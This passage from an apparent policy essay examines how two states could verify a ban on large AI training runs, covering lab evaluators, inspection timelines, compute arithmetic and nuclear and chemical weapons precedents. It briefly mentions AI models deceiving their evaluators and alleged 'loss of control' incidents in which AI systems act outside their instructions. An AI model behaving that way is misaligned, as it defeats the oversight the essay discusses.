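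In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. He still finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the White House accord, which would mean that the accord requires very little. Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so B could at least learn what nobody had checked.

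Money can also compromise an evaluator. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

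### China's inspectors, and what a foreign state would need

Unlike American evaluators, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms without an invitation, but their power depends on how a company uses its model. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so a model used only by a laboratory or an army could fall outside them. Publishing a model's weights might not count as offering a service either. A newer Chinese framework recommends that developers check safety during training and lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it isn't binding.

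| Arrangement | What it provides now | What a foreign state would need as well |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Access by agreement, and redacted public reports | A say in choosing them, chip counts and job records, and a right to receive their findings |
| The White House accord's external auditor | A voluntary pledge | A legal duty, common standards, and protection if the company dislikes the result |
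| China's regulatory inspections | Legal powers over models behind public services | Coverage of internal and military models, foreign witnesses, and records that outsiders can check |

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the general point that such evaluators solve the problem "inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". Even an honest American evaluator has to obey American law, and Washington might forbid it to tell Beijing what it found. A Chinese regulator would be in the same position. The simplest remedy may be to have people from both states work together at each site, with neither side able to send a report that the other hasn't seen.

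### One alarm, from the first reading to a verdict

Suppose a cloud company in state A runs a hall of 16,000 H100s, which A has declared as inference chips. On 1 March, a power meter that both states trust detects the regular pattern of power use that training produces.

At about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, the hall would need 180 days to complete a forbidden training run from scratch. But if it were finishing a saved model already trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would pass the limit in 18 days. The two states therefore need a timetable that lets them stop the job before then.

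| Step | Deadline | What would close the case | What would escalate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Day 3 | A identifies a job that fits both the readings and the records | The explanation fits neither |
| Focused inspection | Day 7 | Repeated calculations match the records | Records are missing or the results differ |
| Wider access | Day 12 | The model's full history stays below the limit | Part of its history is missing |
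| Temporary halt | Day 14 | A produces the missing history | A can't produce it, or doesn't stop the job |
| Formal finding | Day 30 | No violation, or an error that A has corrected | A violation, or no conclusion because A withheld evidence |
| Referral | After the finding | A agrees to a remedy | A rejects the finding |

On day 3, A replies that a customer was adapting a model with 70 billion weights, using 10 billion tokens of text. At six FLOP per weight per token, that takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which the hall could finish in 11 minutes. The rhythm has lasted three days, long enough for about 400 times as much work. A may have looked up the wrong job, so B shouldn't accuse A of lying, but B still needs a better answer.

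B's inspectors then visit only that hall. The site's staff may cover screens and papers unrelated to the alarm, a practice that chemical weapons inspectors call managed access. The inspectors read the chips' identifiers and pick ten hours at random from the period in question. A takes the saved weights and data for those hours to the neutral data centre, where computers repeat the training.

According to the records, a software company rented the whole hall to train a new model. It planned to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the agreement didn't require it to declare the run in advance. The cloud company had forgotten to tell A's government that the chips were no longer doing inference. If the repeated calculations match, and the model started from the random numbers both states had agreed on, B can close the case, finding that A made a false declaration but that no forbidden run took place.

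The result would be more worrying if the first saved weights already contained a partly trained model. B would then ask for the earlier training records, the rental contracts and interviews with the engineers. If this evidence showed 10^25 FLOP of earlier work on declared chips, the planned total would be 3 × 10^25, still well below the limit. If it were missing, B couldn't tell whether the earlier work came to 10^25 FLOP or 9 × 10^25. Even running at the full rate since 1 March, the hall would add less than 8 × 10^24 FLOP by day 14. A halt on that day would therefore still come in time, provided the meter had detected the job within its first four days.

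Wagman recommends that governments agree in advance on the warning signs that will trigger a pause, including unusual increases in computing. Here the trigger would be a job whose history A can't explain. A would stop that job, and both states would hold keys to an encrypted copy of the model. Stopping the job would protect only partially, because A might already have copied the weights to another site.

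The pause would also be expensive for an honest A. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, leaving 16,000 of them idle from day 14 to day 30 would cost about $12 million. A could reduce the loss by moving the chips to other work that B can check. B could agree to compensate A if the finding cleared A, which would discourage B from asking for a halt over every odd reading.

A finding of violation should require stronger evidence than a halt does. The rhythm in power use justifies questions but doesn't prove how much training took place. Repeated calculations that reveal the earlier training, together with engineers' accounts or job records from another cluster, could prove it. If the evidence remains incomplete, the finding should be "no conclusion" and include a list of what is missing, because this gives B very different grounds for continuing its own restraint than "no violation" would.

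### If A refuses to open the door

North Korea shows what an inspectorate can do when a state refuses it access. In 1992 the country declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

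On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The board didn't need to know how much plutonium existed, because the refusal itself broke North Korea's obligations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the case as a success for detection, but the finding did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

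When North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009, it also broke what Georgia Tech calls the continuity of knowledge. Without seals and cameras, outsiders had to rely on satellites, traces of gas in the air and seismic readings. Returning inspectors can count what is present, but they may never be able to reconstruct what happened while they were away. A gap of about a week in monitoring A's chips could hide the end of a forbidden run.

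A may have a legitimate reason to refuse, so the agreement could require it to offer an alternative within two days, such as a neutral inspector, a different entrance or readings from a second meter. B would presume a violation only if A rejected every reasonable alternative. Meanwhile, B would keep using satellites and any other methods that didn't depend on A's permission.

### Company, cloud provider or government

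In the example, a software company owned the model, a cloud company ran the chips and A's government signed the declaration, so if the run was forbidden, it may be unclear who broke the agreement. Under general international law, a state isn't automatically responsible for what private companies do. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is stricter. It makes each state responsible for its country's activities in space, whether the government or a company carries them out. A and B could adopt the same rule. B would then have to prove only that the run took place, not that A's ministers knew about it.

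What the ministers knew would still affect how B ought to respond.

| What may have happened | Evidence for it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The software company deceived the cloud company | False job descriptions, or payment through a front company | A stops the run and prosecutes the company |
| The cloud company deceived the government | Its internal records differ from those it submitted | A corrects the declaration and inspects the company's other sites |
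| The government knew or gave the order | State funding, orders to staff, or a regulator that ignored warnings | B treats the breach as deliberate and reconsiders its own restraint |

A's conduct after the alarm is also evidence. A government that has been deceived has good reason to seize the records and share them. But a guilty government might blame a company to protect itself, so a quick prosecution doesn't prove that the government was deceived.

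It is even possible that no person ordered the breach. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and none of the incidents ITPro describes is a secret training run. But if AI systems can act outside their instructions, an agreement that covers only deliberate breaches could leave B without a remedy.

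### Who may declare a violation?

Under a treaty between two states, each can reach its own verdict. The United States announced in 2014 that Russia had tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty. Russia denied it, and no court or board had the power to decide. The United States left the treaty in 2019. A commission with equal numbers of members from each state would also deadlock over any serious accusation. Adding one neutral member would prevent this, but that person would decide every case on which the two states disagreed.

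Larger bodies vote, and their members don't judge only the evidence. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for the resolution and China against it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that verification loses legitimacy when great powers dominate what happens to the results. It also cites Iran to show that consequences can come decades after a breach is detected. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses whether the world should want an "IAEA for AI" and examines how the IAEA and the OPCW handled difficult cases, including Iran.

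Syria is the clearest example of sound technical work leading to political deadlock. On 4 April 2017, an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. OPCW investigators confirmed that the victims had been exposed to the nerve agent sarin, and a joint OPCW-UN team then investigated who was responsible. Laboratories found impurities that matched sarin made from Syria's own stockpile, including in samples the Syrian authorities had supplied. In October, the team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

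Syria and Russia rejected the conclusion. Russia objected that the team had not visited the town and had relied on samples whose handling it couldn't fully trace. Those objections were fair to raise, but Russia also vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council, which ended the investigation. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

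A and B could avoid part of this problem by keeping the technical findings separate from the political verdict. Experts would publish what the meters, records and repeated calculations showed before either government voted on what the results meant. Their mandate would continue until they had finished, so neither state could end an inconvenient case by letting the mandate expire. Referral to the Security Council would achieve little if A and B were the United States and China, because each could veto any action against itself. The case would probably have to go to the two leaders in the end, and either could still leave the agreement.

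### Could the inspectorate become too powerful?

A body that could enter every large data centre, read companies' records and stop their chips would have knowledge and power that no organisation has today. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A member state might use such a body to spy on a rival, favour its own companies or keep a competitor from catching up.

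Past inspectorates give some grounds for that concern. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Powerful states can also control an inspectorate by threatening the people who run it. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, and pointed to the risk that members would withhold funds if he stayed. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful.

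As safeguards, Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large-scale computing, using methods that keep models and data confidential, and having both sides examine and restrict the monitoring devices. They are especially cautious about devices that could also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

The number of approvals required affects how easily a state can block a decision. Suppose A, B and three neutral states each hold a key to a system that can switch off AI chips. If any three keys are enough, B and two neutral states can shut down A's chips, and the three neutral states can do so even if A and B object. If the system requires four keys, B needs all three neutral states, so A can block a shutdown by winning over one of them.

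*Governing dual-use technologies* also stresses the need to balance transparency against privacy. The parties could limit what inspectors can misuse by rotating them between sites, logging every file they open, and letting the inspected state complain to a separate panel. None of these measures would reliably stop a state from recruiting an inspector as a spy.

For the agreement between A and B, a weak inspectorate seems more dangerous than a strong one. In North Korea and Syria, investigators found good evidence but could not make anyone act on it. That could change if governments built remote switches into every AI chip, because whoever controlled the switches could disable a country's economy or parts of its army. A and B don't need such a switch to verify their agreement, because B can ask A to halt the disputed job and then check the meters to see whether A has done so.
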